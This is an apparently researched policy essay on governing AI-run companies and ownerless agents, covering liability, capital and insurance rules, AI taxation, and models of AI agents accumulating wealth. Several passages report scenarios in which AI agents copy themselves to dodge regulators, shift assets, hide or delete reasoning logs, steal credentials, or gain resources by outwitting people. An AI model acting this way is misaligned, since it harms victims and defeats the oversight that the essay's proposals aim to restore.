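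But dissolution destroys future profits only if the business cannot start again. A restaurant that has to close loses its location and probably its staff, whereas an agent could copy itself to a new company, along with its customer list and what it has learned about the trade. The new company would earn most of those profits, so the threat of dissolution would add little deterrence beyond the threat of losing $1 million.

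### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

*The Rights Monster*, released in December 2026 by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, warns that companies run by AI systems could copy themselves to evade the law. Hoel and Aguirre call these companies "machine corporations", or M-corps. In their main scenario, as Markovic (2026) describes it in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them.

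Hoel and Aguirre, like Harari, worry that an M-corp faces no threat of prison and can therefore break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that a company's legal responsibility ultimately rests on identifiable humans.

How much this matters depends on how often people go to prison. Suppose the owner of the waste company runs it herself and would pay $4 million to avoid a prison sentence. If every punishment included prison, dumping would cost her $2.5 million on average, which is more than the $2 million gain. If only one punishment in ten included prison, the average cost would be $0.7 million and she would dump the waste. An M-corp would face an average cost of $0.5 million and would dump it in either case, so it would behave worse than she does only in the first. The difference between them is largest for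 crimes such as fraud, where offenders have a realistic chance of going to prison.

Their third concern is evidence. Proving a company guilty of a crime often requires proving what its employees intended. An M-corp's intentions would be somewhere in its reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in formats that are harder for people to read. The number of documents seems the lesser problem, since prosecutors can use AI to search them and human managers usually leave no written record of their reasoning. Unreadable or deleted logs would be much more serious. Delaware's draft partly avoids this difficulty by presuming that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

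### What human-run shell companies already do

People have long used companies with few assets to limit what victims can collect. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued its owner, who had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court refused to make him pay personally on the facts alleged. He also did not have to put much money into each company, because state laws typically set no minimum capital for forming one, as Shavell noted in 1986.

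| Problem for the victim | Human-run shell company | AI-run company |
|---|---|---|
| It has too little money | Common and usually legal | The same |
| It moves assets to a sister company | Possible, but people must arrange it and may later testify | Faster and cheaper, with fewer witnesses |
| It reopens under a new name | Staff and equipment have to move | Software can move in minutes, though physical assets can't |
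| Nobody seems responsible | A paid director may know nothing, but somebody usually profits | The same if a human owns it; possibly nobody if it is ownerless |
| Its records are hard to interpret | Investigators can question employees about their emails | Investigators may have only the logs |

Most of the gaps come from company law, and AI management makes them easier to exploit. A court can already undo some transfers that a company makes to cheat its creditors, but someone must sue each time, which becomes impractical if the assets move every hour. The lack of a human beneficiary is closer to a new problem, but it arises only in a company without an owner, so an M-corp with a human owner would not have it.

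If a capital requirement applied only to AI-run companies, a fraudster could avoid it by appointing a relative as manager and still letting the agent make the decisions. A requirement that covered every company in a dangerous line of business would be harder to avoid.

### A responsible human for every company

Hoel and Aguirre would require any company that registers or does business in a country to name a person who genuinely controls it and answers for its conduct. Markovic lists their other proposals:

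- a national registry that gives each agent an ID, like a licence plate, linked to a human supervisor;
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read;
- more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm; and
- updated international standards against money laundering, which could cut M-corps off from banks.

The first proposal would restore the threat of prison but do little to compensate victims, since few people could pay $10 million. It would also create a market for people willing to act as the accountable human for money, and Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to prevent this. Regulators could make it harder by testing whether the person has real control. For example, they could ask the person to halt the agent and explain its latest accounts, which someone who lends their name to 500 companies probably could not do.

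They also leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. A country could exert some influence by pressuring banks, but not over an M-corp that earned and spent only stablecoins.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

A minimum capital rule keeps out companies that have little to lose. In the waste example, a minimum just above $4 million would remove the incentive to dump. But such rules also exclude useful businesses. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but is so unlikely to that the expected damage is only $100,000. A business willing to pay that $100,000 should be free to operate, yet a $2 million minimum might exclude it. In his 2005 model, the best minimum is always lower than the harm a party could cause, because a party with almost enough money to cover the harm already has nearly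 the right incentives.

The capital must also still be available when the victim wins. Delaware's draft would require owners to top it up, but an agent that controls a bank account can empty it in seconds. Holding the capital at an independent bank would be safer if the company could withdraw it only after the deadline for claims.

With insurance, a person or company can cover a large loss without holding the full amount. Shavell considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, they must pay a premium of about $5,000, so they are less likely to take up the activity unless it is worth the risk. Few such people would buy this much coverage voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others.

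Whether insurance makes people more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If a person with $100,000 in assets could cause a $500,000 accident, a precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save them only $100 on average without insurance. An insurer that covers the full loss and can see the precaution can lower the premium by $500. If it cannot see the precaution, coverage weakens the incentive, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium stays the same. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best capital requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either can be better when they cannot.

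AI agents could be easier to insure than human managers because an insurer could run an agent through thousands of simulated jobs before setting a price. But the company might later switch to a cheaper model or give the agent access to a second bank account, so the insurer would need to keep checking the model and its permissions. Insurance also suits accidents better than deliberate violations, such as dumping waste on purpose, because courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers serious wrongdoing.

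The liability rule also affects how much care a company takes. Suppose a delivery company with $1 million has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and a $60,000 safety system would halve the risk, preventing $500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careful, but it can lose only the $1 million it has. The system therefore saves it only about $50,000, so it doesn't buy one. Under a negligence rule, a careful company owes nothing, so the system saves it $100,000 and is worth buying. Shavell shows that, for this reason, a negligence rule generally gives parties that can't pay for all the harm they cause a stronger incentive to take care. The drawback is that victims of a careful company get nothing.

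Capital and insurance rules are most useful for protecting strangers. Shavell argues that they tend to do more harm than good when a company endangers only its own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less or go elsewhere. People downstream of a waste pipe can't protect themselves that way. Customers of an AI-run company may also struggle to do so if they can't tell how reliable its agent is.

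### Making owners and developers pay

Another approach is to make someone richer liable for the company's harm. Shavell explains that this reduces risk to the extent that this person has assets at stake and can control what the company does. An active owner often meets both conditions, but one who could lose a house as well as an investment might decide not to start a useful business. Limited liability exists largely to encourage people to start such businesses.

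The developer of the AI model will often have far more money than the company that uses it. US courts are still working out when developers must pay. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to its chatbot for months before he killed himself. The company asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that its service was not a product. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument.

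Since 1 January 2026, California has not allowed defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI to argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill AB 316 created. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

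Suppose a landlord's AI agent turns off the heating in an empty flat to save money, and a pipe bursts and floods the flat below. The landlord cannot escape liability by saying the agent made the decision on its own. But the tenant below must still prove the rest of the case. California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The landlord can argue that the pipe was already cracked, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

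A developer who is barred from arguing that "the AI did it by itself" could revive much of that defence by arguing that the agent's plan was too unusual for any careful developer to have foreseen. This will be true more often as agents become more inventive. Courts could limit the defence by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. For example, a developer could easily predict that some agents would try to break into computers, even without predicting how they would do it.

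AB 316 would prevent an AI-run company from blaming the AI that manages it, since the company used the AI. It would not give the company any more money to pay damages. When the company can't pay, the law helps the victim most if it also exposes a solvent owner or developer to liability, and even then only if that party was legally at fault.

Legislators could go further and make developers pay for all harm their models cause, whether or not they were careless. That would compensate more victims, but developers cannot supervise every customer, and the customer's instructions may be the real cause of the harm. It may also be unclear who the developer is. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay on soniafpearson's Substack, points out that somebody may have retrained the model or merged it with one from another developer. A company planning to break the law could also choose a freely downloadable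 model whose developer is outside the court's jurisdiction.

### Making ownerless agents hold assets

The essay is mainly about ownerless agents, which include those that people release deliberately and those that belong on paper to a shell company with no money to pay claims. It discusses, as a thought experiment, whether making such agents hold assets would improve their behaviour, but does not recommend doing so.

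The threat of losing money could deter an agent only if the agent wants money and will still exist when the penalty comes. A court must also be able to identify the agent and reach enough of its assets to matter. Like Arbel and colleagues, soniafpearson expects most agents to value money, since even one that only wanted to read Proust would have to pay for computing.

Identifying the responsible agent is harder, because an agent is a program that calls an AI model, and it can switch models or run several at once. Arbel and colleagues would solve this by giving agents a company, called an A-corp, and a digital certificate. But the essay notes that an A-corp has a human owner, which an ownerless agent lacks. A court might take money from the agent's account while the software that made the decision kept running elsewhere with a new account.

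The essay suggests making agents register by requiring identification from anyone who rents computing power. It quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which is presumed unlawful and which law-abiding businesses may refuse to serve. People who traded with such an agent could also become liable for what it did. An agent might still get around these rules by running on private hardware, stealing credentials or paying a person to open an account for it. As the essay concedes, the measures would mostly catch agents willing to obey the law anyway, though they would make it more expensive for the rest to operate outside the system.

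Requiring capital before an agent can register also creates a paradox, because the agent must already have earned the money outside the system or persuaded somebody to lend it. Deterring the violation in the waste example would take $4 million, while the typical seller on Base takes in a few dollars a month. A strict capital rule would therefore exclude nearly all ownerless agents unless someone else put up the money. The backer would then have a strong reason to monitor the agent, and victims could recover their losses, at least up to the amount of the deposit. A computing provider could demand the same deposit from whoever rents its machines, which would not require changing the law to let AI systems own property.

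## Taxing income earned by AI agents

Tax authorities have nobody to bill for the income of ownerless agents. But governments could lose far more revenue from agents whose owners pay everything they owe. If a translation agency replaces a translator with an agent, it pays tax on any extra profit, but US law taxes profits more lightly than wages. Tracing missing owners would not recover the lost wage taxes, so governments would need a separate measure for that, such as a higher tax on profits.

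### What a worker and an agent cost after tax

Suppose a translator will do a job only if she takes home $100, and taxes on wages take 30% of what her employer pays. The job then costs the employer about $143. An AI agent can do the same job with $60 of computing and other services, and its owner wants a profit of $10 after tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the owner must make $12.66 before tax, and so must charge $72.66. An owner who evaded the tax could charge $70.

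| Who does the job | Price | Tax on wages or profit |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | $142.86 | $42.86 |
| Agent whose owner pays tax | $72.66 | $2.66 |
| Agent whose owner pays no tax | $70.00 | $0 |

Evasion accounts for only $2.66 of the $72.86 difference between the translator and the untaxed agent. The government loses $40.20 when the honest owner's agent replaces the translator, and another $2.66 if the owner evades tax.

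These figures overstate the total loss. The translator may find other work, the customer can spend the savings on something else, and the companies that supply the $60 of services pay some tax. Evasion would matter more if agents made large profits, or if they competed mainly with one another, because a price advantage of nearly 4% could win many customers who don't care who owns the agent.

Some owners can get most of that advantage legally. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. At Microsoft's rate, the agent's price would be $70.25.

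### Giving up an agent to avoid tax

In *We're putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people might disown their agents to avoid tax. A business owner could pay for an agent, deduct the cost as a business expense, tell the agent what to do and then renounce ownership. The agent would still answer the business owner's email and run much of the business. Nobody would report any income, because the agent would provide services rather than money.

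Cowen expected ownership to become even easier to disclaim when agents create other agents. If governments left ownerless agents untaxed, those agents would undercut human workers, and people would release too many of them. Progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, would make this worse, because people would want to disown an agent only if it would keep following instructions.

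Disowning software to avoid tax on its work saves less tax than it seems to. People already pay no tax on the work their own software does for them at home, just as they pay none on their dishwasher's work, so disowning the software would save them nothing, and somebody else might claim it. A business that gets free help from disowned software has lower costs and therefore a higher taxable profit.

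An owner could save more tax by renouncing ownership if the agent sold its services to strangers and passed the money back. But US courts have long held that income is taxable to the person who earns or controls it, even if someone else receives the payment. A former owner who still directed the agent and collected its earnings would probably owe the tax, so the scheme would depend on hiding the arrangement. It is harder to say who owes tax when the agent earns money from strangers and spends it on better services for its former owner, who never receives a payment.

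Cowen also considered taxing the agents themselves. He suggested that their tax rate could be higher than humans', since agents do not give up leisure to work, but that a very high rate would leave them less to invest in improving themselves. He also wondered what would happen if a country such as Estonia offered its agents' work tax-free.

### Fagan's rules for finding an owner

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) answers Cowen by arguing that old principles of property law could give most agents an owner, who would then owe the tax.

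When someone can trace an agent to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the principle that gives a cow's owner the calf. Under this principle, an agent created by another agent still has an owner. He imagines a company, Parent, whose agent looks for inventions that could link existing patents. The agent secretly sets up its own company and uses some of these inventions to sell medical software. Fagan would give the new company and its profits to Parent, because Parent made the business possible and would invest less in such agents if it could lose what they produced.

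If nobody can trace the agent, ownership would depend on where it runs. On a private server that only one firm uses, the firm would own it, again by accession. On a public cloud, where a provider such as Amazon rents computers to many customers, the agent would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access to it, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Fagan would not automatically give it to Amazon, because Amazon did nothing to attract it and has no special reason to improve it.

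Capturing an agent may cost more than the agent is worth, in which case governments or charities could subsidise the capture or offer a bounty for an agent that does harm. Fagan opposes making the government the automatic owner, because it would not control the agent until someone captured it, and private hunters would have no reason to capture it.

An agent might sell translations from a rented server and make $10 a day. If the rental account is in a real customer's name, accession works well, because the tax authority can get the name from the cloud company and bill that customer. If someone opened the account with a stolen identity, the tax authority may be unable to find that person. The private-server rule does not help either, because the cloud company has many customers.

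Capturing an ownerless agent would normally require breaking into its account. US law forbids this, though Fagan notes that legislators could change the law. But a right to capture agents would put ordinary customers at risk, because someone may be unable to tell an ownerless agent from one whose owner values privacy until after the break-in. The cloud company has the account records and can stop the machine, so it might capture most ownerless agents before anyone else could, even if the law did not automatically make it their owner.

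The first-taker rule could also reward tax evasion. Someone could release an agent anonymously, let it save its untaxed income for five years, and then "capture" it to become its legal owner. To prevent this, the law could make whoever captures an agent pay the agent's overdue taxes from its wallet.

Bounties would be a poor way to raise revenue from an agent this small. A 21% tax on its income of $3,650 a year would raise about $767, so a government that paid $10,000 for its capture would need about 13 years to recover the money. A bounty makes more sense for an agent that is stealing from people, because each day of delay could cost more than the reward. Even then, some people might release harmful agents to collect the bounty.

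### Collecting tax from an agent's wallet

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not appear to have published guidance on AI agents' wallets. Under its general rule, stated in *Reminders for taxpayers about digital assets* (2026), every taxpayer must report income from digital assets, whether or not a broker sends them a form. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, the natural reading is that its income belongs to whoever it acts for, much as Delaware's draft would treat an AI-run company's earnings as its owner's income.

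An honest owner may still struggle to account for every transaction if an agent makes thousands of payments a day. This is a minor problem if the agent uses a stablecoin, whose value barely changes. But if people pay the agent in a memecoin, it may make a taxable gain or loss each time it spends some.

Governments can collect some tax without knowing who the owner is. One method is backup withholding, in which a business keeps back part of a payment for the government when the customer has not supplied a taxpayer number. It will become more relevant to cryptocurrency brokers in 2027, with some transitional relief, according to TokenTax's *New IRS Crypto Tax Guidance for 2026*. Backup withholding could collect tax from an ownerless agent that exchanges tokens through a broker. But Coincub notes a gap in the reporting rules for decentralised finance, in which programs trade directly on a blockchain.

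A tax on what agents buy would be harder to avoid. The essay Cowen co-wrote on soniafpearson's Substack points out that agents need computing, hardware and energy, which people sell for ordinary money. If suppliers added a 5% tax, the translation agent would pay $3 on its $60 of costs, slightly more than an honest owner would pay in profit tax. Registered businesses could subtract this tax from their own tax bills, so only agents without a registered owner would bear it. Agents that run on private hardware or buy from foreign suppliers would still escape the tax.

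*Taxation of Autonomous AI* (Avi-Yonah, Brasil Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each autonomous AI system legal personality and its own company, which would pay tax separately from its owners. Fagan objects that a system could hide its income, just as a human owner could, by creating untraceable agents to collect payments and pass them on. Separate taxation would therefore work best on systems whose income is already easiest to tax.

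### Replacing lost taxes on wages

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes alone to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a government could raise from labour as AI takes over more work. A higher tax rate brings in more from each dollar of wages, but it also makes people work less. At the rate that raises the most money, revenue as a share of the economy's output is

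s / (1 + εs),

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to their after-tax pay. Suppose ε is 0.5. If labour receives two-thirds of income, roughly its share today, the maximum is 50% of output. If labour's share falls to 10%, the maximum is about 9.5%. Total US tax revenue is around 25% of output, and with the same ε, labour taxes could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%.

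Korinek and Lockwood note that labour taxes could still raise more money than they do today if AI made the economy much larger. But the government would collect a smaller share of output, perhaps when many more people needed its help.

They recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption, such as a sales tax, which people pay whether their money comes from wages or from owning agents. A consumption tax that replaced all current US taxes would need a rate of about 37.5%. On a $70 translation sold to a consumer, it would raise $26.25, ten times as much as the profit tax, because it applies to the whole price. Hidden owners would also pay it when they spent their agents' earnings in shops. In their model, the government uses the revenue to make equal payments to everyone, so the system as a whole favours people with less.

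Losing wage taxes need not worsen public finances overall. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, describe a study by economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modelled several ways AI might affect the US economy. In every scenario, AI reduced projected federal debt after 30 years by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. The largest reduction came when workers lost their jobs to AI and the savings went to the wealthy. A government can collect less on each automated job and still gain if total income grows enough. But even in the best scenario, debt would rise from 101% of GDP to about 126%.

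### Taxes on computing, tokens and robots

American politicians and business leaders have proposed several taxes aimed at AI itself. Many of these proposals concern tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process.

| Proposal | What the government would tax | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Cuban, investor | Tokens processed by commercial AI providers, at under 50 cents per million | About $10 billion a year at first |
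| Representative Greg Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher; rates rise with unemployment | Not given |
| Representative Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by large data centres, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies, once | About $7 trillion |

Cuban's estimate of $10 billion a year, which Digital Today reports, is plausible. AI providers were processing about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025, according to ranbeer, so a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have raised $9 billion a year. But $10 billion is only slightly more than 0.5% of what payroll taxes raise.

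A fixed charge per token also becomes a heavier tax as prices fall. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but doubles the price of one that costs 50 cents. The AI Daily Brief reports that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. It also reports that critics expect American customers to switch to foreign providers. According to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*, Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own machines. An ownerless agent could therefore avoid the tax by using an exempt model.

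Rep. Greg Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), avoids the problem of falling prices by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. Its rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*), and the money would pay for new jobs in areas such as housing and child care. According to Casar's office, a company that uses a freely downloadable model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax. This would close part of the gap in Cuban's plan, but it would not cover an agent that no company runs.

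The tax would do little to keep the translator in her job. If all $60 of the agent's costs were for AI services, a 3% tax would add $1.80 to its price. The rate would have to be about 117% to make the agent as expensive as the translator. Gordon and Patel explain that AI taxes in general face a conflict between discouraging the use of AI and raising a lot of money, because a tax high enough to discourage use shrinks its own revenue.

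Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes when a consumer buys an AI service, but not when a business uses AI to produce something else. Taxing business use could make firms choose more expensive methods just to avoid the tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also favour a surcharge at the point of sale and want researchers to prioritise token taxes.

Taxes on computing power and robots face a similar objection, because they fall on the equipment that makes the economy more productive. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes Brookings, which likens such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Supporters see slower automation as a benefit. The economist Simon Johnson calls a tax on computing a sensible way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), and Bill Gates wants to tax both robots and tokens because the current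 system favours replacing people with machines. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a robot tax might steer companies towards tools that help workers, but they expect this to stop working once human labour has lost most of its economic value.

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Salinas's electricity tax. Electricity use is easy to measure, but the tax would charge a data centre the same for streaming films as for running agents, and companies could avoid it by building elsewhere.

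The Sanders bill is on a different scale because it would take ownership through a one-time transfer of shares. *Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund for Americans* (Miller, 2026) gives a figure that implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion, but the shares could lose value before the public received much from them. Korinek and Lockwood point out that an unexpected tax on existing wealth cannot discourage investments already made, but it resembles expropriation, and investors may fear that the government will do it again. They prefer public funds that invest in AI companies early.

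Gordon and Patel would tax income from capital more heavily across the whole economy, such as by raising rates on corporate profits and capital gains. They report that if the US taxed the gains in the job-loss scenario at ordinary income rates, federal debt would fall below its current share of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood are more cautious, because taxing the ordinary return on investment discourages saving. They would rather tax consumption and "rents", which are profits beyond what investors needed to justify investing, while humans still do most of the spending. Under either approach, governments could tax AI profits without defining a robot or counting tokens.

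### Taxing an AI system that owns capital

A consumption tax does not apply to money that no human spends. Korinek and Lockwood therefore also model an extreme case in which a single AI entity owns all the capital, uses some of the output for its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on what the government collects from the AI entity.

The government's problem resembles deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose the AI entity has $1 million of capital, which grows by 20% a year after its own spending. An annual 50% tax on the total would raise $600,000 in the first year, but the capital would shrink by 40% a year. A 4% tax would raise only $48,000 in the first year, but the capital would keep growing by about 15% a year, and from the fifth year on the lower tax would raise more each year than the higher one.

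In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. This result doesn't depend on the AI entity's goals or productivity, but it does depend on a convenient assumption about how willing people are to wait for higher consumption. Under an assumption that Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate is about 11% with the same 20% growth.

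Corporate tax could be a starting point, since it already applies to entities that aren't human. But it would need major changes, because companies can currently deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, and these deductions exempt much of the ordinary return on capital. The model also assumes that the government can find the capital and tax it every year. That might be possible with a registered company, but not with an untraceable agent that moves its savings between wallets.

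## Whether AI agents could accumulate a large share of capital

Capital means the inputs other than labour that are used to produce goods and services, such as factories, computers and land. Korinek and Lockwood start from an AI entity that already owns all the capital. Existing AI agents own nothing and control very little, so they would have to build up a large share from almost zero.

The argument that agents could do this has five premises:

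1. Agents can keep some of what they earn.
2. They save more of it than people do.
3. Their savings earn at least as high a return as people's savings.
4. They do not die or divide their wealth among heirs.
5. Nobody takes the wealth away.

An agent "keeps" income in this sense only if no human can take it back, so income in a wallet that its owner can empty does not count. An ownerless company like Bayern's would meet the first premise by holding legal title, and a program whose owner has vanished would meet it through practical control alone. The argument therefore does not require AI systems to become legal persons, although legal title would make it much easier for them to hold land or shares.

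### How quickly a small share could grow

If AI-held wealth grows at a rate of gA a year and human wealth at gH, the ratio of AI-held to human wealth after t years is

R(t) = R(0) × e^((gA − gH)t).

Suppose AI agents hold 0.1% of all wealth, so people have 999 times as much, and agents' wealth grows faster than people's by a constant gap. Agents hold half of all wealth once the ratio of their wealth to people's has grown 999-fold. With continuous compounding, the number of years this takes is about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 999) divided by the gap between the annual growth rates. If the gap is 5 percentage points, or 0.05, it takes about 138 years.

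| Gap in growth rates | Years to reach half, starting from 0.1% | Years to reach half, starting from 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 691 | 1,382 |
| 5 points | 138 | 276 |
| 20 points | 35 | 69 |

Even 0.1% of the world's wealth is hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than agents control today. But starting with a thousandth of that share would only double the time agents need to reach half of all wealth. Their early growth would also be easy to overlook. If agents started with 0.1% and their wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would hold only about 3% after 69 years, but 99.9% after 276 years.

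If an owner's only income comes from investments, their wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the fraction of the return they reinvest. If everyone earns 10% a year, and agents reinvest all of it while people spend half, agents' wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than people's, even though agents are no better at investing. With the same saving habits, a 20-point gap would require returns of 40% a year, which are hard to imagine for a whole economy unless machines can build more machines very quickly.

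People also save from their wages, which raises gH. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026) warns that if office workers lost their jobs for long periods, families would draw down savings and retirement accounts and stop building assets from wages. That would widen the gap, but it would help human investors as well as any agents with savings.

The fourth premise adds less than it seems to. When a rich person dies, the estate passes to other people, so the total that humans own does not fall. Death matters mainly because heirs may spend more than their parents did. Agents can also end, for example when a hosting company switches off a server and nobody else has the key to the agent's wallet.

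### What taxes, gifts and seizures would change

If AI-held wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than other wealth, a 2% annual tax on AI-held wealth alone would cut that gap to 3 points. AI agents would then take 230 years to hold half of all wealth, rather than 138. The same tax on everyone's wealth would leave the gap unchanged.

What the government does with the money matters more. If it gives the proceeds to people who save them, the tax limits the agents' share permanently. For a tax rate τ below the gap, that share settles at

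1 − τ / (gA − gH).

With a 5-point gap, a 2% tax would limit agents to 60% of wealth and a 4% tax to 20%. A tax above 5% would shrink their share towards zero. With a 20-point gap, a 2% tax would let them reach 90%. If people spent the payments instead of saving them, the tax would only slow the growth of the agents' share, unless it was high enough to close the gap. These results assume that the government can find the wealth.

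Gifts speed up accumulation, and even small ones matter because agents start with so little. If people gave agents 0.1% of human wealth every year, the wait would fall from 138 years to about 76. Such gifts need not be charity; for example, a founder makes one by putting money into a company and then giving up ownership.

Theft, lawsuits and confiscation also slow the growth of agents' wealth. If every agent had a 5% chance each year of losing everything to people, the losses would cancel a 5-point gap in annual growth between agents' wealth and people's. A single mass confiscation would have less effect. Taking 90% of AI-held wealth while the share was still small would set agents back about 46 years with a 5-point gap, but less than 12 years with a 20-point gap. Governments would have to repeat the confiscation to keep the share small, and this might get harder each time if they had come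 to depend on the agents' businesses.

### An economy of machines

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered two ways that ordinary people might lose out, according to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In one, the richest people use technology to give themselves superhuman intelligence. In the other, superintelligent machines break away from humanity and pursue their own ends. Either group would be vastly more productive than ordinary people and gain control of more and more of the resources people need to live.

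Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, sets out a model of the second case that treats humans and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Output is

Y = F(Ah·Lh, Am·Lm, T),

where Lh and Lm are human and machine labour, Ah and Am are their productivity, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. People and machines divide the output between them. Unproductive machines compete with people for resources, so more machines mean fewer people. More productive ones add enough output to support a larger human population. But nothing in the equations requires humans to be present. Machines could produce goods that only machines use, which Korinek calls an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines".

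In a market economy, AI agents' share of capital depends on how much they start with and how fast they accumulate more. They may accumulate it faster than people do because they are more productive or more patient. They could also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. None of this requires consciousness. Korinek gives the example of computer viruses, which already take over computing power without it.

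If AI agents keep multiplying while the supply of land and energy stays fixed, they endanger people by bidding up the price of both. A family that owns its land is protected at first, but it may sell when an agent offers more than any human buyer would. Korinek therefore suggests reserving some property for humans, with restrictions on their rights over it. Another option is a regular income that covers the cost of living.

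The model shows that a machine economy is possible, but it does not establish that one is likely or explain how machines would acquire their first assets. Darden's article treats Google and Facebook as today's closest examples, noting that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. But those companies have human shareholders, so spending on machines can grow enormously without the machines owning anything.

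### Trammell and Patel on human heirs

In the much-discussed essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use similar arithmetic to reach a different conclusion. They assume that people will own the machines, and they ask which people will own them and how unequal those owners will be.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. They argue that once machines can replace workers everywhere, additional capital no longer needs additional workers, so this correction stops and capital's share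 rises towards 100%.

Capital is already very unequally distributed. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, US income scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and shares in public companies probably well over 0.9. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses are of little use for building robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved and earned at the same rate from this starting point, the Gini score for income might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

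If some people keep saving or earning more than others, their share of capital rises further. Private companies hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and small investors mostly cannot buy into them. In the long run, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to belong to those who start out richest, save the most, and take enough investment risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bust. They also expect trusts and foundations to hold a growing share, because these can stop heirs from spending the money. They favour high, progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries.

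### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the starting point in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. He accepts that labour's share of income could fall a long way, but argues that it reaches zero only in extreme cases, such as an economy with no task in which people have a comparative advantage. Trammell's follow-up for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, considers whether people's taste for human-made goods and services could keep labour's share high, and concludes that it probably could not. Labour's share also matters for AI-held wealth, because as long as people earn good wages, they can keep adding to their savings, and agents gain on them more slowly.

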